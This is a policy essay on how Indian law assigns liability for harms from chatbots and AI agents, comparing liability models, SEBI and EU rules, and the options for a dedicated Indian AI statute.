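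In a civil defamation case, Asha must show that someone communicated a damaging statement about her to another person. It is enough that Ravi read the chatbot's answer. If she had asked the chatbot about herself and told nobody, she would have no claim. She does not have to prove that the website meant to harm her. Criminal defamation, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the accused intended to harm her reputation, or knew or had reason to believe that the statement would harm it. A company that has never heard of Asha is unlikely to meet that test. Its defence would be weaker if she complained and the chatbot was still repeating the story a month later.

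Ravi might say that he was warning other wholesalers in good faith. That defence would be easier to make if he had checked the facts and then messaged one of them privately. The developer is harder to pursue because it is abroad. A 2010 American law prevents American courts from enforcing foreign defamation awards that fall short of American free-speech protections, so Asha might win in Pune and still collect nothing unless the developer had assets in India.

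The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 offers Asha limited help. Krishnamurthy (2026) points out in *India's AI Governance Regime* that the Act applies to "all goods and services" and that the consumer authority can order a company to stop an unfair practice or withdraw a service. If the website advertised its answers as "verified", the authority could act on the advertisement. But the Act mainly protects people who pay for goods or services, and Asha paid for neither. Its product liability chapter defines a product as something in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which does not easily fit a language model. That chapter also excludes economic loss, and counts emotional distress only when it accompanies an injury, an illness or damage to property.

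Krishnamurthy expects Indian courts to hold the company that deployed the AI system responsible, because it chose to use AI and controlled how it was used. A court would ask whether the company had tested the system, kept a person involved and monitored the results, and would not accept as a defence that the model was too opaque to understand. This is a sensible reading of general legal principles, but it is a lawyer's forecast rather than a summary of decided AI cases.

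One company can also hold several of these roles. X runs a social network and offers Grok, a chatbot that can post on it. After users had Grok make sexual images of women without the women's consent, MeitY called X's reply to its questions "inadequate" and asked how Grok's design, data and filters prevented misuse, according to Supreme Court Observer. X could have safe harbour for a user's post but not for an image its own chatbot made.

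Even the platform's position is less secure than it used to be. In September 2026 the government questioned whether Meta was an intermediary for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (Hindustan Times, *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads*, 2026). One can reasonably argue that it is not, because Meta helps choose who sees an advertisement and section 79 generally bars an intermediary from selecting the receiver. If Ravi had paid to promote his post, the platform might therefore be easier to sue.

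### Four models of liability

Suppose a developer could spend 10 million rupees a year on a filter that checks accusations of crime before its chatbot shows them. The filter would cut false accusations from 100 a year to 20, and each costs its victim 200,000 rupees. It would prevent 16 million rupees of harm a year, so a good law should lead the developer to buy it.

The table compares strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, with fault liability, under which it pays only if it was careless. It assumes that a court would find the developer careless if the developer left out the filter, but not if the developer used it.

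| Model | Share of victims who claim | Developer's yearly cost without the filter | Developer's yearly cost with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All | 20 million rupees | 14 million rupees |
| Strict | One in ten | 2 million rupees | 10.4 million rupees |
| Fault | All | 20 million rupees | 10 million rupees |
| Fault | One in ten | 2 million rupees | 10 million rupees |

Under either model, the filter saves the developer money if every victim claims, but costs more than it saves if only one in ten does. Few people in Asha's position would sue, so the cost of making a claim may well matter more than the choice of model.

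**Fault-based liability** rewards reasonable precautions and tolerates honest mistakes. Its main weakness is that victims must prove that someone was careless with a system they cannot examine. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled against him in 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent.

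Under **strict liability**, victims have less to prove, and companies have a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of. But the cheapest precaution may be to stop an AI system from mentioning a person at all. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after it falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a block also affects everyone else called Brian Hood, and politicians might welcome one on their own names.

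**Liability shared by degree of control.** Each company would be liable according to its control over the harm, which gives it a reason to fix what it can. The developer can improve the model's accuracy, and the website can stop the chatbot from answering questions about criminal records. But the companies will argue over their shares at the victim's expense. If a court assigned 60% of Asha's 200,000 rupees to the developer and 40% to the website, and the developer never paid, she would receive only 80,000. The law could avoid this by letting her collect the full amount from the website, which would then have to recover the developer's share.

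Under **conditional immunity**, a company that meets set conditions pays nothing, as with safe harbour. If the filter were the condition, the developer's costs would be the same as under the fault model in the table, but the government would decide in advance what was enough, instead of a judge deciding afterwards. Companies would know what to do but would have little reason to do more, and the 20 people the filter missed would get nothing.

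Conditions on safe harbour also give officials power over products. In July 2026 MeitY sent notices to WhatsApp about a planned username feature, citing impersonation, phishing and other scams. According to Nadkarni, this raised questions about whether the government was in effect using safe harbour to approve products before launch. An AI developer whose immunity depended on satisfying MeitY might find it hard to refuse an unreasonable request.

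A law could use different liability rules for different harms. Strict liability suits an AI agent that pays the wrong person, because the loss is easy to measure and little harm is done if the agent refuses a doubtful payment. For false statements, a better rule might give the company a few days after a complaint to correct the error, and make it strictly liable if the chatbot then repeats the statement. People harmed before the correction might go uncompensated, but companies would not have to stop their chatbots from discussing real people.

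### What the AI Governance Guidelines recommend

MeitY's Guidelines of November 2025 favour a mix of shared liability and conditional immunity. According to a February 2026 summary by the Press Information Bureau, the Guidelines recommend "graded" liability that depends on a company's function, the risk of harm and the care it took. So a hospital that used AI to read scans would have heavier duties than a shop that used it to write product descriptions.

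The summary acknowledges that it is unclear how to divide liability between developers, deployers and users, and that users often lack an accessible way to complain. The Guidelines recommend official guidance on how existing laws apply, as well as audits, self-certification and mandatory complaint systems. According to Khaitan & Co, the committee behind the Guidelines also wanted amendments on liability and clarity on how the IT Act classifies generative AI. Prasada's reply eight months later did not provide that clarity.

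Graded liability is fair to companies, but the summary does not explain who pays when someone is harmed even though everyone took reasonable care. If nobody does, the victim bears the whole loss. The law would have to specify who pays in such cases, and almost any rule it adopted could be described as "graded".

### SEBI's rule for the securities market

SEBI already holds the firms it regulates responsible for the AI tools they use, including tools they bought from someone else. The February 2025 amendments, listed in AZB & Partners' tracker, make these firms responsible for the security of investors' data, the AI output they rely on, and compliance with the law.

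For example, a stockbroker might buy a chatbot that tells a client a fund has no exit fee when the fund charges 1%. If she withdraws 500,000 rupees, she loses 5,000. She can complain to the broker without finding out who built the model or why it made the mistake. The broker can try to recover the money from the chatbot's supplier, and has a reason to test the next chatbot before buying it.

The Reserve Bank of India may be moving in a similar direction. On 24 June 2026 it released draft guidance that would extend model risk management at banks and other lenders to AI systems, under board-approved policies, according to Khaitan & Co. The draft deals more with how banks control their models than with whom they must compensate.

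SEBI's approach is the best Indian starting point for a wider law because it gives the customer one obvious company to turn to. It would be harder to apply elsewhere, because SEBI licenses brokers, knows where to find them and can punish them, whereas anyone can put a chatbot on a website. A small deployer may also have to accept a contract in which a large developer refuses to cover the deployer's losses, so the law might need to limit such terms. SEBI's rule makes firms answer to their regulator, but it does not itself set compensation and offers nothing to an outsider like Asha.

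### What the European Union dropped and what it kept

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 to make fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they could have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output, but the victim would still have had to prove that fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.

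The EU kept its other reform, a new product liability directive adopted in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either or both, and the manufacturer must then prove otherwise.

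These rules would help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but they would do little for Asha. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. They do not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, such as the 48,000 rupees that an AI agent might send to a fraudster. If India copied the directive, its law would leave out two of the harms that Indians are most likely to suffer from chatbots and agents. The directive's rules on evidence are more worth copying, because they would help with almost any claim against an AI company.

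### The two drafts and the parties with an interest

The contents of the two liability drafts that the government reportedly commissioned are not public, and it is unclear whether either draft is finished. SuperKalam describes them as frameworks for AI models, and Vision IAS says the discussion is about the liability of platforms and developers for content that models generate. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the drafts may deal mainly with chatbot output and much less with the actions of AI agents.

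Companies that have spoken publicly tend to want shared liability. Manish Mohta, founder of the technology company Learningspiral.ai, told Outlook Business that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties", including users. He has a point, since a developer cannot prevent every misuse of its model. But a user who believed a false answer that was stated confidently is usually less at fault than the company that supplied it, and less able to pay.

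The Data Security Council of India, a body set up by the software industry, published a guide to liability for AI agents on 30 October. It shows how existing legal doctrines apply when several companies supply parts of one system, and proposes no new standards, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026). The guide should help companies write better contracts with each other. It could also support an argument that existing law is good enough, though the council calls it a discussion paper and has invited comments.

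Companies and their lawyers have been more prominent in this debate than consumers. A consumer with a claim of 5,000 or 50,000 rupees probably needs one company to approach, access to its records and a way to get a decision without hiring a lawyer. A rule that divides liability precisely among four parties may be worse for that consumer than a cruder one that makes the deployer pay first.

The government will often be the one deploying the AI system. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. If a private lender had to compensate people whom its software wrongly refused, a pension office should have to as well. The ministry drafting the law may like this part of any liability scheme least, because the compensation would come from public money.

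## Does India need a separate AI statute, and of what kind?

India probably needs new legislation on AI, though not necessarily a single Act covering every use. The IT Rules bind only intermediaries, so they don't cover a police force that uses facial recognition or an employer whose software rejects job applicants. Lawyers also doubt that all of the rules are valid. But a broad Act could burden small companies and become outdated quickly, and it would need a regulator that the government might be slow to appoint.

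### Do the IT Rules go further than the Act?

Two lawyers, Chopra and Pande, in *The boundaries of rule making*, set out the case against the October 2025 draft of the rules on AI-made media. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Section 87 of the IT Act lets the government make rules to carry out the Act, not to change it.
2. Section 79 protects neutral platforms, which must not modify what users send and need to act only when they learn that something is unlawful.
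3. The draft made large platforms check whether uploads were synthetic before displaying them, and label those that were. A platform that does this inspects and alters content in advance.
4. The draft also declared that such actions would not breach the neutrality condition. A rule cannot rewrite a condition that Parliament put in the Act.
5. The draft therefore changed who deserves protection, which only Parliament can do.

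The government issued the final rules under section 87 too, as SabrangIndia noted. Those rules kept the check before publication, so most of the argument still applies.

Parts of that argument are weaker than they look. A platform that shows "AI-generated" beneath a video has not changed the video. Writing metadata into the file does change it, but that duty falls mainly on the service that made the video. Section 79 also requires "due diligence", and that phrase doesn't limit diligence to what a platform does after a complaint. The government can add that the rules don't force anyone to label anything, since a platform that refuses only loses an exemption. That is formally correct, although few large platforms would risk losing it.

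The check before publication is harder to defend because it applies to every upload, not only to material that a platform has learned is unlawful.

Indian courts accept valid rules made under an Act as "law" that can restrict speech, but not a ministry's letters or instructions. Chopra and Pande therefore go too far when they argue that only an Act of Parliament can restrict speech. Their objection depends on whether the rules are valid.

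Courts have accepted similar arguments before. In 2021 the publishers of LiveLaw, a legal news site, argued in the Kerala High Court that new rules on digital news went beyond the Act they were made under, because the Act did not provide for regulating digital news. That August, in a separate case, the Bombay High Court suspended online publishers' duty to follow a government code of ethics, on the preliminary view that the duty went beyond the Act. In 2024 the same court struck down a rule on a government fact-checking unit, partly for the same reason. A challenge to the AI rules would therefore have a real chance of success.

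A simpler version of the argument, that rules on AI must be invalid because the Act never mentions AI, is a poor one. The Act does not mention social networks either, yet nobody disputes that it applies to them. Financial Express attributed something close to the simpler version to legal experts in November 2025.

The kind of company the Act covers matters much more. SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* argue that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude are not intermediaries. If that is right, the IT Rules can't bind them, and the government has to amend the Act to include them. The online generator Vikram used to make his fake video of Asha might then have had no duty to label it, even though labels and watermarks are easiest to add at the generator.

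The pending court cases mostly attack rules other than the labelling duties. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) counted seventeen petitions against the 2021 rules in the Delhi High Court. In Bombay, the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani argue that the amended rule on government removal notices exceeds the Act, according to Supreme Today AI's *Regulation of Online Content and Intermediary Liability*. Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026) reported that the court adjourned their petitions on 11 September without setting a new date. A newer petition in Delhi concerns a February rule requiring large platforms to use automated tools to find copies of content already restricted under legal orders. According to Jha's *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court*, the petitioner, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing, blames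 the rule for the blocking of birthday wishes and a wedding invitation that featured the party's leader.

Officials seem to have taken the legal risk seriously. When Financial Express predicted an AI law, it said officials wanted one "to avoid possible legal challenges". An Act would end the dispute over the ministry's powers but not the one over free speech, because Acts must also comply with the Constitution.

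### What existing law does not cover

The IT Act is technology-neutral, as the government often points out, so it forbids people to do with AI only what it already forbids them to do without it. Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants, and the software marks down people from certain districts because few of them were hired in the past. India has no general law against discrimination by private employers, and preferring one district to another is usually legal. The applicants will probably never learn that software rejected them. If Parliament thinks they should know, it has to create a new duty to tell them.

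Pattanaik, who wants an AI Act, also objects to how India makes its current rules. A single ministry writes them and Parliament never votes on them, so they are easy to issue and to reverse. He cites the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which found that most countries in the Global South have only non-binding frameworks, and these cannot give anyone enforceable rights.

Several digital rights groups share his view. WITNESS was concerned that MeitY had started to regulate AI by amending platform rules instead of developing "a dedicated, comprehensive AI framework". The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the AI Governance Guidelines rely on voluntary measures, such as transparency reports and audits, which companies can drop when they become inconvenient. It promised to campaign for a "statutory basis" for AI governance in an article republished by The Wire as *Green Light for AI, Orange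 for Rights*.

### The case against a new Act

MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines contain the official case against a separate law. The committee that wrote them thought each sector's regulator should regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. The RBI, for example, knows more about lending than a general AI regulator would, and can change its directions within weeks. But the committee opposed a new law only "at this stage", and its action plan listed drafting new laws among the long-term tasks. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser took a similar position in a January 2026 white paper, preferring technical controls backed by existing law (Bansal, 2026, *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*). Britain also has no single AI statute, according to Chambers.

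Industry has shown little support for a standalone AI law. For *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and none of the industry representatives supported one. One start-up founder said India's advantage lies in building applications, so heavy duties on companies that deploy AI would hurt India more than countries that build the models. The interviews are two years old and anonymous, but more recent statements are similar. *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (IANS, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026, five days after the minister promised a consultation paper, IBM's head in India, Sandip Patel, praised the country for regulating without "stifling innovation and investment". He also called AI governance critical, so he might well accept a light law. The Data Security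 Council of India, an industry body, proposed no new standards in its October guide to liability for AI agents.

In 2024 most of the activists and academics whom Mohanty and Sahu consulted did not want a comprehensive law yet either. One feared it would lack the nuance that different uses of AI require. Industry and civil society therefore disagree more about whether companies and the state should have any binding duties than about whether to pass a comprehensive law.

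A broad law can become outdated quickly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the launch of ChatGPT, and legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The EU amended the Act in 2026, before most of its duties on high-risk systems had taken effect.

Testing and documentation requirements would burden small firms most. If meeting them cost 2 million rupees for a hiring tool, a start-up with yearly revenue of 20 million rupees would spend a tenth of its revenue, while a company with revenue of 20 billion would spend 0.01%. Exempting small firms would remove this burden, but it could also exempt products that affect many people, since a start-up with twelve employees can sell a hiring tool that screens a million people. It would be better to exempt low-risk products than small companies.

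Perhaps the best objection to a separate AI Act is that the state may lack the capacity to enforce it. The Data Protection Board still had no members more than three years after Parliament passed the DPDP Act. A new AI regulator could easily be delayed as long. Companies would then pay lawyers to prepare for the Act while people like Asha had nobody to complain to.

### Four forms the law could take

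| Form | Scope | Regulator | Penalties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended IT Act | Platforms, plus AI companies if Parliament adds them | MeitY, with adjudicating officers in the states | Loss of safe harbour, compensation, prison for some offences | MeitY reportedly reviewing gaps, no bill |
| Narrow Indian Act | Deepfakes and agents, perhaps also liability and sandboxes | Unknown | Unknown | Reported plan, no text |
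| Risk-tiered law: EU AI Act | Banned uses, high-risk systems, transparency, general-purpose models | National authorities, and the European Commission for general-purpose models | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Partly in force, with most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Framework law: South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact systems, generative AI, very large models | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars) | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines |
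| Framework law: Japan's AI Promotion Act | Research, use and national planning | A headquarters led by the prime minister | None | Fully in force since September 2025 |

**Amending the IT Act** would probably be the quickest option, and Mohanty and Sahu reported that MeitY was considering it in 2024 for that reason. A few clauses could define AI developers and deployers and expressly allow the government to require labels and checks. That would answer both Chopra and Pande's objection and SFLC.in's. But an amendment would leave nearly everything important to later rules by the same ministry, and would do little about hiring software or police cameras unless Parliament extended the Act far beyond online services.

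**A narrow law on deepfakes and agents** would be closest to the July press report. It could contain the consent rule and a short list of payments and decisions that an agent must not make alone. Companies would find it easy to understand, and small firms that work with neither deepfakes nor agents could ignore it. SFLC.in also prefers rules aimed at particular harms, and pointed to an October 2025 Election Commission advisory. The advisory tells parties and candidates to label synthetic campaign material and keep records of who made it. They may not misrepresent a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent, and must remove such material within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report of it. But with a narrow law, each new problem would need another Act.

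**A risk-tiered law** sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. Under the EU's Act, the maker of a spam filter has almost no duties, while the maker of a chatbot must ensure that people are told they are talking to a machine. A hiring tool is "high-risk", so its maker must test it, document it, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Pattanaik would borrow this design while learning from Europe's mistakes. A risk-tiered law would cover the Chennai applicants, which the narrower options would not. But the EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were not ready. India would need such standards too, for products that work in many more languages.

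**A framework law** sets out general aims and a few duties, and leaves the details to the government. Japan's version has no fines, but its government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, which are expected to cooperate. India already has most of this in the Guidelines, the AI Governance and Economic Group and the IndiaAI Safety Institute, so copying Japan would change little.

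South Korea's Act is a more useful model for India. It lists areas where AI can seriously affect people, including health care, hiring, loans and public services. Companies in those areas must manage risks, arrange human oversight and tell users in advance that they use AI. The maximum fine is too low to deter a large company, and it applies to only a few breaches, such as failing to notify users or ignoring a government order. India could adopt the short list of areas, set higher fines for large companies, and let the RBI and SEBI enforce the duties in finance. A new body would then have to cover only sectors without a strong regulator, so it would be easier to staff.

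There is some sign that the government wants more than a narrow law. In April 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the AI Governance and Economic Group was set to advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models. That framework would cover much more than deepfakes and agents, though the group may have changed its position since.

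### Would the law bind the government?

The summaries of the July press report mention trials of AI in public services, but not whether the state would have to follow the same rules as companies. Pattanaik thinks this question matters more than almost anything else in the law. His main example is a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because Telangana's software confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Officials trusted the software, nobody explained the decision, and in his account no law required anyone to review it.

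The last claim is a little too strong. Indian courts have long held that officials must hear people before taking away a benefit. But a widow too poor to buy rice can't afford to go to court, so she needs the decision checked before her rice stops.

Other critics give examples from policing. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) points to facial recognition at railway stations and crime-prediction software, and argues that under the current framework "AI can be deployed first and questioned later". *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026), a policy critique, finds that India's laws define the state's discretion more firmly than the safeguards against it.

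The Internet Freedom Foundation has suggested some of what such safeguards could include. In The Wire, it criticised the Guidelines for not requiring public registers of the algorithms used in welfare and policing, a right to deal with a human for essential services, or a tribunal for people harmed by algorithms. It also explained that citizens can't easily find out about these algorithms because the DPDP Act weakened the right to information law, and because that law doesn't cover the private non-profit company behind Digi Yatra, the facial recognition system at airports.

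The courts are unlikely to fill the gap. In August 2026 the lawyer Narendra Kumar Goswami asked the Supreme Court to make the central government disclose its high-risk AI systems, publish an independent audit of their bias within six weeks and take steps towards legislation. The judges replied, "We are not the experts," according to the Free Press Journal. They expressed no opinion on the merits and asked the authorities to consider his suggestions.

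A register could list each system's purpose, supplier and legal basis without revealing how to evade it. Police forces will object that disclosure helps criminals, which is a fair reason to keep a system's settings secret, but not its existence. Policing is also mainly a state responsibility in India, so some states may resist a national law that directs their police.

Choosing a regulator and penalties for public bodies would need more care than for companies. MeitY would struggle to punish the Home Ministry, and fining a pension office would only move public money between accounts. An independent body with the power to suspend a system and restore people's benefits, with arrears, would be more effective. The EU's AI Act offers a partial model. It will require public bodies to assess how high-risk systems would affect people's rights before using them, and to register most of those systems.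 But the Act exempts national security, and India would probably want an exemption at least as wide.

### Would it cover developers of the most capable models?

The July summaries do not mention safety duties for the companies that build the most capable models. Such duties would depart from the Guidelines, which favour regulating how AI is used. But MeitY's explanation for its late consultation paper, as Hindustan Times reported it, suggests the ministry may now be considering them. Some companies might support such duties. Mohanty and Sahu noted that Microsoft had called for new laws in India aimed at "highly capable AI foundation models".

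Lawmakers usually decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used to train them. A rough estimate is six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of words or word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word fragments would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, above which a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk". A model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's 10²⁶.

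Developers above the EU's threshold must test their models for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under California's lighter approach, in place since January 2026, the largest developers must publish how they plan to manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state.

Thresholds of this kind would spare most Indian start-ups, which build on other companies' models. The government is supporting twelve large and eight small Indian language models, according to Nadkarni. Few if any of these are likely to be big enough to reach the threshold. The main drawback is that computation is an increasingly poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Parliament should therefore let the regulator change the threshold, or also cover smaller models that perform well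 in tests of hacking ability.

India would also be regulating companies that are mostly abroad. It could make compliance a condition of selling in India, but a company might then delay its launch there or not launch at all. To avoid repeating the EU's tests, India could accept safety reports prepared for other governments and ask the IndiaAI Safety Institute to test only what those reports leave out, such as how well a model's safeguards work in Tamil or Bengali.

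The law could also impose a more modest duty on developers, to notify CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, a few weeks before they release a model with strong hacking ability in India. This would give banks time to repair their software before the release. The law should make clear that developers need only give notice, not get permission, or it would revive the licensing system that MeitY abandoned in March 2024.

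### Can technology do the work of law?

According to a University of Essex commentary, Vaishnaw has called for a "techno-legal" approach, in which software helps to enforce legal duties, since at least May 2025. The idea began as an alternative to an AI statute. The Principal Scientific Adviser's white paper argued that traditional "command-and-control" laws cannot keep up with systems that adapt and cross borders, according to a summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026). Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that, by October, the promised consultation paper was to be the foundation of a techno-legal framework. Later that month, the minister was calling for a law as well.

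India's system for sharing bank data shows how this can work. A customer who wants a loan approves a digital record of which data the lender may fetch, for what purpose and until when. Software checks the lender's request against the record and refuses it if the date has passed. This protects the customer better than a rule that an inspector might enforce two years later.

But once the lender has the data, the software cannot monitor how the lender uses it. *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, from iSPIRT, a think tank that promotes the approach, concedes that current technology may be unable to enforce limits in advance on how AI uses data. It recommends starting with a basic system and improving it as failures appear. This is a reasonable way to develop software, but the people affected by the early failures need a remedy that the software doesn't provide.

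The Internet Freedom Foundation has a different objection. The Guidelines suggest that digital records could give each company in the AI supply chain a permanent identity, so that regulators can trace who is liable. The foundation warned in The Wire that such tools are "not neutral" and that, together with Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, they could deepen surveillance and exclusion. A system that can trace every deepfake to its maker can also be used to identify people who joke anonymously about ministers.

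Technical controls work best for rules that software can check, such as a spending cap or an expiry date. They are bad at judging whether a video is satire or a refusal was fair, and they apply a mistaken rule as strictly as a good one. A fingerprint reader in a ration shop can ensure that only cardholders collect rice, but it takes a law to make the shopkeeper serve a labourer whose worn fingertips the reader fails to recognise.
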